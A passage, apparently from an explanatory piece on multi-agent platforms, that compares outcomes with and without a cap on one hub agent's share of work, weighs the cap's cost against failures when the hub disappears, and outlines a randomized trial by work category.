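| Hub's share of the work | 60% | 20% |
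| Success on an ordinary day | 86% | 82% |
| Success on the first day without the hub | 64% | 80% |
| Further days until success reaches 80% | 4 | 0 |

On a platform with 100 jobs a day, the cap prevents 40 failures over four days if the hub is lost, but it causes 4 extra failures on every ordinary day. Counting failures alone, the cap is worthwhile only if the hub disappears more than once for every ten ordinary days, which would make the hub very unreliable. The case for the cap is stronger if many failures at once do more damage than the same number spread over months, as they might for a hospital or a payment system.

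A rule that does well in simulation still needs a live trial. Applying it to a random half of searches would give misleading results, because a hub that reaches its cap in one half could take more work in the other. The platform should instead divide work into categories that share few agents and randomly choose which categories get the rule. For example, it might apply the rule to translation but not to bookkeeping. It should repeat the trial when the choosing agents switch to new models.
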